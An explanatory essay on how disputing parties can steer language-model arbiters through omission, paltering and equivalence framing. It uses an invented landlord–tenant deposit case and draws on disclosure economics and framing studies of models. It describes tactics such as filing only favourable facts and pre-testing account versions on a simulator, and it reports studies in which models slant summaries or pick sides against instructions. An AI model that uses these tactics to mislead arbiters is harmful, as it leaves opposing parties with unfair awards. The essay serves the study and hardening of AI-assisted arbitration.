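# Strategic misreporting and one-sided framing of facts before language-model arbiters

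## What a language-model arbiter has to go on when the facts are disputed

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing and then train it further to follow instructions. Anyone can instruct such a model to act as an arbiter and decide a dispute. The model then issues a finding or an award, either alone or with a human who reviews its work.

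The only text a language-model arbiter has about a case is its prompt, which contains instructions, the rules that apply, perhaps some exhibits, and each party's account, meaning everything that party tells the arbiter about what happened. The model then produces a verdict and reasons for it. It can also draw on general knowledge from its training. In a dispute over a floor, for example, that might include how many years varnish tends to last, but the model's only information about the particular floor is what the two parties chose to put in.

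Human judges did not witness the events either, but a court can call a third party who did, order a party to hand over a document, or ask a party an unexpected question. A model that gets one prompt and returns one answer does none of these things, so it decides without the facts that both sides left out.

A mediator can do well without establishing what happened, which an arbiter usually has to do. The mediator collects reports from both sides and proposes a settlement, which they may refuse. *Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o, then a leading model, in this role on 50 invented disputes, some of them about conflicting evidence. Evaluators who did not know who had written each message rated the model's messages as good as or better than human ones in 84% of cases. None of the human writers had experience as a mediator, so the result is weak evidence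 about how the model compares with professionals. The model did well partly because the humans often proposed a very specific solution or said who was at fault, and the evaluators marked them down for it.

### A deposit of 1,200 euros

Take an invented case. A landlord and a tenant quarrel over a deposit of 1,200 euros after a two-year lease. These are the facts:

1. The tenant paid the deposit. The lease and a bank record prove it.
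2. Both signed a report when she moved in. It describes the living-room floor as lightly worn and the kitchen cupboards as sound.
3. Dated photographs from the day she left show a metre-long scratch in that floor and a swollen cupboard under the sink.
4. The landlord paid 700 euros to have the floor sanded and varnished and 300 euros for a new cupboard. He has both invoices.
5. The floor had last had new varnish eleven years earlier. An old invoice proves it, and only the landlord has that invoice.
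6. The tenant wrote to the landlord about a leak under the sink, and he sent a plumber five weeks later. The messages are on both their phones.
7. The tenant made the scratch by dragging a wardrobe, and she told the landlord so when she handed back the keys. Nobody else was there and nobody wrote it down.
8. At the same meeting the landlord looked round, found only the oven dirty, and said the rest of the flat was clean. Nobody wrote that down either.

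The landlord wants to keep all 1,200 euros, with 700 for the floor, 300 for the cupboard and 200 for cleaning. The tenant wants all of it back. The award is the amount returned to her, from 0 to 1,200 euros. An arbiter who knew all eight facts might charge her 150 euros towards a floor that was nearly due for varnish anyway, 50 for the oven, and nothing for a cupboard that stood under a leak for five weeks, which would make the award 1,000 euros. Reasonable people could reach a different figure, but 1,000 is used here as the fair award.

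No arbiter ever gets this list, of course. It gets his account and her account.

The two could also disagree about the law, such as who pays for ordinary wear. An outsider can check such claims because statutes and judgments are public, and a recent Canadian case depended on such a check. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), a Quebec Superior Court judge set aside a human arbitrator's award. The arbitrator had dismissed a care provider's claim, estimated at 1,225,000 dollars, because the notice of it came too late. Every scholarly article and precedent he had relied on was fictitious. The case numbers led to unrelated decisions, and nobody could find the article. The judge concluded that the arbitrator had, more likely than not, delegated his authority to an AI tool and given up reviewing the result. No state court seems to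 have annulled an award written by AI before, according to Wolters Kluwer's commentary on the case, *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*.

Nobody can look up what the landlord said when he took back the keys. The Quebec judgment also suggests that a court would do little about a mistake of that kind. A judge asked to set aside an award may examine the procedure but not the merits, so even a surprising or legally tenuous decision stands. If the arbitrator had cited real cases but believed a misleading account, his award would very likely have stood.

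### Systems in use and on trial

The American Arbitration Association, a large provider of private dispute resolution, offers a service called *AI Arbitrator* for two-party disputes argued on documents alone. It opened the service for construction cases in November 2025 and has since added commercial cases. Both parties must opt in.

Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the claimant files a statement with evidence and legal authority, the respondent has ten business days to answer, and the claimant may reply. The model summarises each side's filings, and the parties comment on the summaries. The model then drafts an award with brief reasons. The parties never see this draft, which a human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites before signing the result.

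It is unclear how much of the deciding the human does. The association insists that a human arbitrator always decides, but under its rules the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI. In *Judge Dread?*, the legal scholar Suttle (2026) quotes the association's chief technology officer as saying that the whole concept is "to let the AI lead".

For disputed facts, a more important rule is that the model and the human reviewer may consider only what the parties have submitted. The reviewer can therefore catch an invoice that the model misread, but has little better chance than the model of noticing that the landlord did not submit one. Similarly, the parties' comments on the summaries help to ensure that the model has summarized each party's account correctly, but they don't help if the account itself was misleading.

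Even when a case is decided only on documents, the parties can file written witness statements that directly contradict each other. The restriction to documents removes the chance to question the people who wrote them. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) therefore seems to overstate the restriction's effect when it argues that it eliminates any case that turns on witness testimony or credibility. The American Arbitration Association was cautious at first. Its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (October 2025) limited the first cases to those without live witnesses or complex factual issues.

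The service had not issued its first award as of March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), so there is little track record to judge it by. That same month the American Arbitration Association (2026) launched a companion product, the Resolution Simulator, which uses the same reasoning as the AI Arbitrator to give a single party a simulated decision on its own submissions. The association presents it as a way to learn how an arbitrator may see a dispute. A party could presumably also use it to test several versions of an account and file the one that does best.

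*We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, 2025) advertises Arbitrus.ai, a private company's "end-to-end" AI arbitration service with a flat fee of 10,000 dollars. The paper reports a test on 100 hypothetical scenarios that found no hallucinations, no incomplete responses and two ungrounded sources. These are the seller's own figures, and none of them measures whether the model can tell which party's story is true.

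Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, sends some customer complaints to Kleros, a platform where randomly selected members of an online community act as jurors. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, by Federico Ast and two others from Kleros, describes what happened when they gave 99 of these disputes to language models with the same instructions the human jurors had used. ChatGPT 5.5 found for the consumer in 3 cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to what the jurors had done. The choice of model therefore changed the outcome in at least 11 cases, even though the files and instructions were the same. The article also recommends panels of many models, which calls for some caution because Kleros is in the business of panels.

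### Ways to misreport

Misreporting is giving an account designed to leave a false impression, whether or not it contains a lie. The tenant could lie by claiming that the scratch was there when she moved in. The landlord exaggerates when he asks 200 euros for cleaning one oven. He could also omit fact 5. If everything he does say is true, this is selective disclosure, which means stating only true facts while leaving out those that hurt one's case.

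Both of them can also slant their accounts through wording. The same damage can be "a deep gouge" in his account and "a mark" in hers. Sometimes two descriptions are logically equivalent but suggest different judgments, which is called equivalence framing. "The floor had gone eleven years without new varnish" suggests neglect by the landlord, while "the varnish had lasted eleven years" suggests a good floor that somebody later damaged.

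A party can also palter, which means actively using true statements to mislead. Both parts of "She signed for sound cupboards, and when she left one of them was ruined" are true, but together they invite the arbiter to conclude that the tenant ruined the cupboard. Todd Rogers and colleagues studied paltering in two pilot studies and six experiments, reported in *Artful Paltering* (2017). They distinguished it from lying by omission, which is passively withholding information, and found that it was common in negotiations and that many negotiators preferred it to an outright lie. Palterers tended to focus on the truth of their statements, while the people they had misled focused on the false impression.

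In practice, a palter nearly always depends on an omission (here, the leak), and it is harder to catch than a lie. An arbiter that compares the tenant's lie about the scratch with the report she signed may notice the conflict, but the landlord's sentence about the cupboard is consistent with every document he files. Fabricated documents and hidden instructions to the model are different problems, closer to forgery and computer security.

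### Talk and evidence

How far an account ought to move an arbiter depends on what stands behind it, and economists and statisticians have terms for this.

*Cheap talk* is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making and that nobody can check. The tenant's report of what the landlord said about the flat (fact 8) and the landlord's denial are both cheap talk.

*Hard evidence* is evidence that a party can withhold but cannot fake. The landlord can withhold the old varnishing invoice (fact 5), but he cannot give it a later date.

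The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing that evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. If the landlord would call the scratch new whether or not it was, his statement has a ratio of 1 and should not change the arbiter's view.

A procedure is *incentive compatible* if each party does best by reporting truthfully as long as the others do. Splitting the difference is not incentive compatible. If the tenant truthfully concedes 200 euros, a landlord who also says 200 keeps 200, while one who demands 1,200 keeps 700.

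### Measuring what an account does to the verdict

To test whether one party's framing affects the verdict, a researcher keeps the facts of each case fixed, changes how that party presents them, and runs the model on both versions. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the verdict changes.

The flip rate means little without the noise floor, which is the share of verdicts that change when the identical prompt is run again. Verdicts can change this way because models usually choose each fragment of text partly at random. A flip rate of 12% is a real finding if the noise floor is 2%, but may be only noise if the floor is 11%. Suttle cites work by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which the same model, given the same facts and law, would often reach different conclusions on hard legal questions.

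In a close case, a rewritten account can have a very large effect without raising the flip rate above the noise floor. Suppose the model finds for the tenant with probability *p* on each run. Two runs on the identical prompt then disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is the noise floor for that case. If the landlord rewrites his account and the tenant's probability of winning becomes *q*, one run on each version will disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*), which is the flip rate. When *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.7, the floor is 18% and the flip rate is 34%, so the effect is visible. When *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.1, the floor and the flip rate are both 50%, even though the tenant's chance of winning has fallen from 50% to 10%.

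Counting which way the verdicts moved helps separate the effect of a slanted account from noise, because noise pushes in both directions and a slanted account should push mostly in one. The Lemon disputes are an example, although the testers there changed the model and kept the accounts the same. A Wolters Kluwer article describes running the same 99 cases through Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Opus 4.8. The two versions disagreed on 11. The article reports no repeat runs of either version, so we can't tell how many verdicts would have changed through noise alone. But ten of the 11 changes favoured the platform and one favoured the consumer. If the versions behaved alike, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least that lopsided would occur only about once in 85 such tests.

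The written reasons suggest that the versions differed because Opus 4.8 was stricter about the burden of proof, the rule that decides who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. One customer disputed a charge of about 60 dollars on a card that had been dormant since 2022, and Lemon produced no authentication records. The older version found for the customer. Opus 4.8 accepted that Lemon's defence was weak but found for Lemon because the customer had not proved their case. Any measured effect of a party's account therefore applies to a particular model version under particular instructions, and may not carry over to the next release.

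When the arbiter sets a sum of money, as with the deposit, averages are more informative than flips. A researcher could run the landlord's account a few dozen times with fact 5 and as many times without it, then compare the difference between the two average awards with the spread of awards within each set. A drop of 200 euros would be hard to attribute to chance if repeat runs rarely differed by more than 20 euros.

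## Leaving out true facts

The landlord can leave out his old varnishing invoice (fact 5 in the deposit case) without writing anything false. How much he gains depends on what the arbiter infers from an account that omits the varnish's age.

### The best three facts out of ten

Suppose a party holds ten facts about its case. Each is favourable with probability 0.7 if the case is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, independently of the others. Before reading anything, the arbiter considers a strong case and a weak one equally likely. The party can file only three facts, so it chooses three favourable ones from the ten.

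A trusting arbiter treats the three facts as a random draw from the file. Each fact has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and the three ratios multiply to about 12.7. Starting from even odds, the arbiter therefore assigns a strong case a probability of 12.7/13.7, or about 93%.

A sceptical arbiter considers how likely the party was to have three favourable facts among ten to show. With a strong case, the probability is 99.8%. A weak case contains three favourable facts on average, so the probability is still 62%. The likelihood ratio is only 0.998/0.617, or 1.62, and the probability of a strong case comes to about 62%.

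The sceptic needs to know how many facts the party had to choose from. If there were twenty, the same three would leave the probability of a strong case at 51%, so the arbiter would have learned almost nothing. The sceptic also needs to know whether the party could have filed more. Suppose the party holds ten facts and could have filed them all, but filed only three. The arbiter should infer that the other seven are unfavourable, because the party would have gained by filing a fourth favourable one. The combined ratio is then (7/3)³ × (3/7)⁷, about 0.034, and the probability of a strong case falls to 3%.

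### When silence gives a party away

That last inference is the core of the unravelling argument in economics. Grossman made the argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Milgrom made it in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). The argument implies that a party will voluntarily reveal even rather bad evidence.

Suppose every landlord keeps his varnishing invoice, and the arbiter knows this. The newer the varnish, the more of the 700-euro repair the tenant should pay, and the arbiter considers every amount from 0 to 700 equally likely. If no landlord showed an invoice, the arbiter would award each of them the average, 350 euros. Any landlord whose invoice justified more than 350 would therefore show it. The arbiter would then award the remaining landlords their average, 175 euros, so those whose invoices justified between 175 and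 350 would show theirs too. This repeats until a landlord who shows no invoice gets nothing. In the deposit case, the landlord's eleven-year-old invoice justified a charge of 150 euros, so he would rather show it than hide it and get 0.

The argument holds only if the invoice is hard evidence and the landlord loses nothing by showing it. The arbiter must also know that he has it and which way he wants the award to go, and must actually draw the inference.

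Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) covers the case where the receiver can't tell whether the other side has anything to withhold. Suppose only half of landlords still have an invoice, and those without one can't prove that they lack it. The unravelling now stops at about 290 euros. The landlords who stay silent are those with no invoice, who deserve 350 on average, and those whose invoice justifies less than 290, who deserve 145 on average. Weighted by their numbers, the two groups average about 290, so our landlord keeps quiet and collects 140 euros more than he should.

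A little doubt is enough to produce this result. If nine landlords in ten had an invoice, he would still get about 168 euros by staying silent, more than the 150 he would get by being open. He would show the invoice only if the arbiter thought about 93% or more of landlords had one. Penalties for withholding evidence or a direct question about earlier invoices could change his decision.

The arbiter could instead assume the worst about every silent landlord. This would stop our landlord from gaining by staying silent, but it would also award nothing to landlords who really have lost the paperwork, and they deserve 350 on average.

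Disclosure costs can also keep a party silent. The records may be expensive to retrieve, or they may contain something confidential that has no bearing on the dispute. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), a theoretical paper, analyses disclosure when such costs vary unpredictably. Full unravelling can still be an equilibrium, because the receiver would assume that anyone who stayed silent had the worst possible evidence. However, whenever an equilibrium with some silence also exists, full unravelling is not neologism-proof, meaning that some group of silent parties could credibly explain themselves and do better. The theory therefore gives an arbiter little reason to count on full disclosure.

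People infer bad news from silence less strongly than the unravelling argument assumes. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a laboratory game in which a sender privately learns a number and can either show it or say nothing. A receiver then tries to guess the number, and the sender earns more when the guess is high. Senders showed favourable numbers but withheld unfavourable ones, which the unravelling argument predicts they would also reveal. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average, and those who withheld most generally expected receivers to guess too high when shown nothing.

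The need for feedback is likely to be a problem in arbitration, because an arbiter who doesn't see why a missing invoice matters will rarely find out that it existed.

### How far an opponent fills the gap

An arbiter doesn't have to interpret one side's silence if the other side supplies the missing fact. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) showed that competition between informed parties with opposed interests can lead even an unsophisticated decision-maker to the right decision. If the arbiter is about to get the case wrong, the party that would lose by the mistake has a reason to produce the fact that corrects it.

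In the ten-fact example, suppose that four facts are favourable, six are unfavourable, and both parties hold all ten. With no limit on filings, one side files the four and the other files the six. A trusting arbiter who multiplies all ten ratios arrives at a 16% probability that the case is strong, the same as an arbiter who had seen the whole file. A tight page limit that allows each side only three facts removes this protection. The three favourable and three unfavourable facts cancel out, so the trusting arbiter arrives at 50% for every file that contains at least three of each.

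The bigger problem is that one party may hold the only evidence of a fact. In the deposit case, the messages about the leak are on both phones, so the tenant will file them if the landlord doesn't. But she can't file the varnishing invoice, which only the landlord has. At most she can point out that he never says when he last varnished the floor, which helps her only if the arbiter treats his silence as evidence.

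Competition has a similar role in *Persuasion Through Selective Disclosure*, a model of marketing and political campaigning in which senders use personal information to decide what to tell each receiver. Laws that require firms to get consent before acquiring that information help receivers only if the receivers are unwary, competition among senders is weak or lopsided, and firms can charge different people different prices. A dispute between a landlord with many invoices and a tenant with none is an example of fairly lopsided competition.

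In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998), Hyun Song Shin compared an arbitrator who relies on two opposed parties with one who investigates alone. The adversarial procedure did better in his model even when the investigating arbitrator was, on average, as well informed as the parties. The advantage came from allocating the burden of proof sensibly. If one side is more likely to have the evidence, as a landlord is when the dispute is about the age of the varnish, its silence should count more heavily against it.

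Shin's arbitrator has to reason about what each party is likely to know, unlike the unsophisticated decision-maker in Milgrom and Roberts. In the Lemon dispute over the dormant card, Claude Opus 4.8 did roughly the opposite of what Shin recommends, finding for the side that was likely to hold the missing authentication records. This is one verdict, and the instructions or applicable rules may have supported it, but it shows how putting the burden of proof on the wrong party can reward the other for staying silent.

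### Models that write one-sided accounts

Many parties will presumably ask a language model to draft their accounts, so it matters whether the model leaves out facts without being told to. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested this with 160 invented scenarios in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and law. Each scenario has three facts in favour of a decision and three against it. A model summarised the six facts twice for the person deciding, once under neutral instructions and once as an employee of an institution that wanted a particular outcome, such as more families enrolling in an insurance plan. The instructions never told it to mislead anyone.

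The institutional goal caused very little omission across 12 model configurations, including GPT-5.4 and versions of DeepSeek v4, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. The share of adverse facts included in the summary fell from 99.60% to 98.52%. It fell most for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, from 99.17% to 95.83%.

The goal had more effect on presentation. In pairs of one favourable and one adverse fact, the favourable fact came first about 11 percentage points more often on average. Giannouris and colleagues also had another model score the wording of each fact as helping the goal (1), neutral (0) or hurting it (−1), and the average score rose by 0.20. In one example, the model described an annual out-of-pocket maximum of $8,900 as "just $8,900".

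Two annotators noticed some of this when they compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which came from the neutral prompt. They picked the goal-driven summary as giving a rosier impression than the evidence warranted in 56% of judgments on the 25 pairs with the highest distortion scores, and in 14% on the 25 pairs with the lowest. When Giannouris and colleagues told two small models to preserve the practical weight of every fact, the shift in wording fell from 0.18 to 0.07 in Qwen3 8B and from 0.23 to 0.09 in Llama 3.1 8B. However, a party who wants a slanted account has no reason to add that instruction.

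For most models, the legal scenarios showed almost no distortion overall. This does not show that models draft fair pleadings, because the scenarios involve institutions informing someone about a decision, not litigants trying to win. There are also only six short facts to cover, so there is little pressure to omit any.

In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half criminal and half private law. Each model summarised every decision four times, once with no role, once as a judge, and once as a lawyer for each side (a prosecutor and a defence attorney in the criminal cases), for a total of 1,600 summaries. Other models then extracted the facts from each decision, labelled them as favourable or unfavourable to one side, and checked which ones each summary included.

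Models included fewer of the facts when they wrote summaries as an advocate than when they wrote as a judge or with no role. Length doesn't explain the difference for o1, whose defence summaries averaged 670 words, compared with 337 for its summaries of criminal cases with no role, and presumably used the extra words for argument.

There is much less evidence that the advocates left out facts that hurt their side. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, the inclusion rate in defence summaries was 1.2 percentage points higher for favourable facts than for unfavourable ones. In summaries written without a role, the gap was 4.7 points. With a DeepSeek model as the evaluator, the gaps were 4.1 and 4.8 points, respectively. On this measure, asking the model to write as a defence attorney did not tilt its choice of facts towards the defence any more than asking for a plain summary did.

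Human readers still saw a strong tilt. Three annotators with Swiss legal training rated the summaries of ten cases. In the criminal cases, they judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, compared with fewer than 20% of its prosecution summaries. The sample was small, and the annotators agreed with each other only moderately. The tilt probably came more from the arguments and emphasis than from the selection of facts.

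Cho and colleagues describe the behaviour as motivated reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the models followed the instructions in their advocate prompts, which were to provide arguments supporting the client, facts that substantiated those arguments, and rebuttals of likely counterarguments.

In both studies the model had the whole file. The omission that matters most is likely to happen before the model writes anything. A landlord who gives a model all eight facts about the flat will probably find most of them in the draft, perhaps with the awkward ones near the end. But if he never mentions the varnishing invoice, the model can't include it.

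### Models that read one-sided accounts

An arbiter has the harder job of noticing what is missing. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested an easy version of this task in *AbsenceBench*. They gave 14 models poems, number sequences and changes to computer code, each alongside a copy with about a tenth of its elements deleted, and asked what was missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2% on F1, a score that penalises both missed deletions and false reports. It scored 95.4% on number sequences but 30.9% on code.

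The models found additions far more easily than deletions. Three of them scored about 99.5% at finding lines inserted into a poem. Putting a visible marker at each gap raised scores on deletions by 35.7% on average, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in noticing the gaps. Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, so they may have particular trouble noticing that a party has left out a single invoice.

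These models all date from mid-2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do much better. But even a perfect score would be weak evidence of how well a model would do as an arbiter, because an arbiter has no complete original to compare with the account. It would have to work from what a full account of a damaged floor normally contains, and consider why this one gives no varnishing date.

An arbiter can also be too suspicious of omissions. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) tested whether models that read both text and images could detect news previews that mislead by omission. General-purpose open models tended to accept misleading previews. Models that reason step by step before answering caught more of them, but also raised many more false alarms by treating minor, harmless inconsistencies as misleading. An arbiter with the same habit would penalise honest parties for harmless omissions, which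 nearly all accounts contain.

A model that detects thin or mixed evidence must also reflect this in its verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) gave models factual claims with a set of evidence and four possible verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence, or not enough evidence. On 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, four recent models picked a side in 21.3% to 48.0% of cases, although the prompt forbade this and demonstrated the "conflicting" verdict three times. They did so at comparable rates when the right answer was "not enough evidence", which is the more relevant failure for selective disclosure.

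In one case, a panel of three models considered the claim that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence contained a general refutation and a qualification about lung patients who wear N95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

Some models apparently detected that the evidence was two-sided but picked a side anyway. When Xu asked in a fresh conversation whether the evidence was materially two-sided, two of the models answered yes for about two thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly picked a side. The error rates depend on the dataset's labels, which nobody has independently checked for the conflicting class. An arbiter often has to name a winner even when the evidence is inconclusive. It should then say that the evidence is inconclusive and apply the burden of proof, rather than find that the winner's story is true.

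Findings on how models combine evidence are more encouraging, although they may not help when true facts are left out. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) split historical trials at London's Old Bailey into separate pieces of evidence and showed them to six models over three rounds, starting with the evidence that favoured either the prosecution or the defence. Without instructions on how to update, the models revised their beliefs in the right direction as evidence came in, and the order had only a limited effect. Where the pieces were roughly independent, the larger models' stated probabilities correlated moderately with those from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

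However, Cheng and colleagues computed those benchmark probabilities by multiplying likelihood ratios for independent evidence, as the trusting arbiter did to reach 93%. That method suited their experiment, because every model eventually saw all the evidence, but it is wrong when a party has chosen what to show. A model could therefore do very well on the Old Bailey cases and still be badly misled by a party that shows only the three most favorable facts out of ten.

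The ten-fact example could be used to test a model directly. A researcher would describe the file and the probabilities, show the model three favourable facts, and ask how likely the case is to be strong. The researcher would say in one prompt that a clerk drew the three facts at random, and in another that the party picked them after reading all ten. The correct answers are 93% for the random draw and 62% for the party's selection. A harder version would present the facts only as one party's filing, because an arbiter in a real dispute has to infer that the party chose them.

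## Describing the same fact in equivalent words

Suppose the tenant in the deposit case correctly writes that she paid her rent "on time in 22 months out of 24", and the landlord writes that she paid it "late in 2 months out of 24". An arbiter can work out either phrase from the other, so both give the same information. If the award still depends on which phrase the arbiter read, that is an effect of equivalence framing.

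Few pairs of descriptions pass this test. "She was late twice" omits the 24-month period, so it is selective disclosure. "A deep gouge" and "a mark" differ in emphasis, and neither implies the other. Even the rent example needs care, because "on time in 22 months out of 24" leaves open whether the rent for the other two months ever arrived.

Tversky and Kahneman gave the classic demonstration in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% took the certain option. When the choice was between 400 certain deaths and a one-third chance that nobody would die, only 22% took the certain option.

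Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, divided framing into three types:

- *Risky choice framing* presents the same gamble as a gain or as a loss. Suppose a mediator proposes that the tenant take 800 of her 1,200 euros. If she refuses, she has a two-thirds chance of winning the whole deposit and a one-third chance of getting nothing. The mediator can tell her that the settlement gives her 800 euros for certain, or that it costs her 400 for certain. People tend to avoid the gamble after the first description and to prefer it after the second.
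- *Attribute framing* presents one feature of a person or thing favourably or unfavourably, as with the rent.
- *Goal framing* presents either the benefit of doing something or the cost of not doing it. The tenant could write "if you return the deposit, tenants will go on reporting leaks" or "if you don't, they will stop". These are not strictly equivalent, since the first could be true and the second false.

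Attribute framing is probably the most relevant to an arbiter, who has to decide what happened. Risky-choice framing is more of a problem for a mediator, whose parties can refuse.

### Building a fair test

A test of equivalence framing needs repeat runs, as any test does, but researchers also have to check that its two prompts are equivalent, which is easy to get wrong. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) gave models moral dilemmas with a statement that the people involved either "should" or "should not" take some action. A coherent model cannot agree with both statements, but it can disagree with both, because an action may be permissible without being required.

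Legal questions can have a similar problem. "Has the landlord proved that the tenant made the scratch?" and "Has the tenant proved that she did not?" put the burden of proof on different people, so an arbiter can sensibly answer no to both, even though they look like opposites. A better pair would ask whether it is more likely than not that she made the scratch, and whether it is more likely than not that she didn't.

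The test should also measure direction, because a party gains only if the verdicts shift in its favour. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) measured this for 20 models of that time, using invented management decisions. Each pair of answers was scored from −1 to 1, where a positive score means a shift in the direction known from human psychology. The score is usually the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, so a model that answers 7 under favourable wording and 4 under unfavourable wording scores 0.43. The average score for framing was 0.41, compared with 0.01 for random answers.

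More recent experiments test newer models and more kinds of wording. But none of the experiments below gave a model two conflicting accounts of the same event, so they offer only suggestive evidence of how models decide disputed facts.

### Gains and losses in advice

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. In one legal scenario, somebody is considering a settlement agreement in a workplace dispute. One version gives a 60% chance that the agreement will lead to a favourable legal outcome, and the other gives a 40% chance that it will not. The favourable probability ranged from 20% to 80%, and two annotators checked that the versions matched. Seven models recommended yes, no or uncertain.

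The recommendation changed in 32.4% of pairs. In a smaller test with three of the models, repeat runs of the same prompt gave different recommendations 7.1% of the time, while runs with opposite frames did so 34.3% of the time. Noise therefore explains only a small part of the effect.

In at least 92% of the 2,153 changes, the loss frame made the model less favourable to the proposed action. The answer went from "uncertain" under the gain frame to "no" under the loss frame in 1,301 cases, and from "yes" to "uncertain" in another 681.

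Only 0.63% of pairs reversed between yes and no. This is less reassuring for an arbiter than for an adviser, because an arbiter usually can't leave a case at "uncertain". If the landlord must prove that the tenant damaged the cupboard, a shift from "yes" to "uncertain" makes him lose.

The rate of change was 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B, 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 33.4% for GPT-5 and 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the seven. Zhang and colleagues report no separate figure for the legal scenarios. The question in those scenarios is whether to take a step with an uncertain result, so they resemble a party's decision about a mediator's proposal more than a finding about a scratch.

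### A vote with two descriptions

In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) found a much larger effect. They asked 82 models to imagine a vote in which every living human chooses A or B, and ran each of two prompts 20 times per model. In the first prompt, anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if less than 50% choose B. In the second, those who choose B die if more than 50% choose A, and everyone survives if more than 50% choose B. The models chose B in 4.3% of responses to the first prompt and 68.8% of responses to the second.

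Wang and Zhang call the two prompts logically equivalent, but they can be read that way only if the reader fills gaps by guessing what the writer meant. The first prompt states that anyone who chooses A will survive, while readers must infer this from the second. The second states that everyone will survive if B wins, which the first never mentions. The second also omits what happens at exactly 50%.

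The rise of 64.5 percentage points therefore reflects emphasis and omission as well as framing, so it is not a good estimate of the effect of equivalent wording alone. It may be a better estimate of the effect a party could have in practice, because parties do not have to use strictly equivalent words.

### "More" and "less"

Arbiters often have to compare quantities, such as the cost of a repair and the value of the old floor. Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, tested six models on 300 comparisons with known answers, each in 14 wordings. A typical item described what two people had spent, and the model had to answer whether the second person's total was more than, less than or equal to the first's. The wordings included neutral questions, direct questions such as whether one person spent "more", and remarks such as "Person A often spends more".

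For each answer *y*, they measured directional error:

DirErr(*y*) = (cases where the model answers *y* and *y* is wrong) / (all cases where *y* is wrong)

"More" was the wrong answer in 213 of the 300 comparisons. Under one neutral wording, Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrongly answered "more" in 26% of those, and the small model Qwen2.5-3B did so in 93%. The models rarely gave a wrong "equal" under neutral wording, but putting "equal" in the prompt raised that error rate to as much as 94%. Smaller models' answers often shifted towards the cue word more than 90% of the time.

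Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not consistently follow the cue. When the cue came at the start of the prompt, direct questions with "more" and "less" produced wrong "more" answers in 20% and 24% of cases respectively, both slightly below the neutral 26%. A remark containing "less" raised the figure to 51%, whereas echoing the word would have lowered it. The model may have taken the remark that Person A often spends less as a hint that Person B spends more. If so, the remark added information about habits, though irrelevant to the question, and this part of the experiment does not test equivalence framing.

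### Who words the question

The wording of the question put to the arbiter can also favor one side. "Should the landlord keep the 700 euros for the floor?" and "Should the landlord return the 700 euros for the floor?" raise the same issue. But if a model answered no to 70% of close questions regardless of their subject, the tenant would win 70% of close cases under the first wording and 30% under the second.

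Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models simple inferences, such as whether somebody who will probably be at a party might be there, and asked whether each conclusion was true or false, correct or incorrect, or valid or invalid. Most models leaned towards either yes or no regardless of the logic.

Hasan and colleagues scored each model by the lower of its accuracy on questions where yes was right and its accuracy on questions where no was right. A model that always answers yes scores zero on this measure, and only 9 of the 29 models beat chance. Accuracy on identical content differed by up to 64 percentage points depending on how the question expressed a negation, partly because an English question like "Is it not correct that...?" often invites a yes.

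Models differ in their bias towards answering yes or no. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared neutral, yes/no, agreement and disagreement versions of the same questions, and found that models tended to answer no in English, whereas people tend to agree. A party who can test the arbiter's model in advance could find out which way it leans and word the issues accordingly.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested for framing bias directly in models that act as judges, although the models were evaluating text and not deciding disputes. Their paper, *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, compared positively and negatively worded questions and found the bias in every judge tested, including o4-mini and GPT-5.

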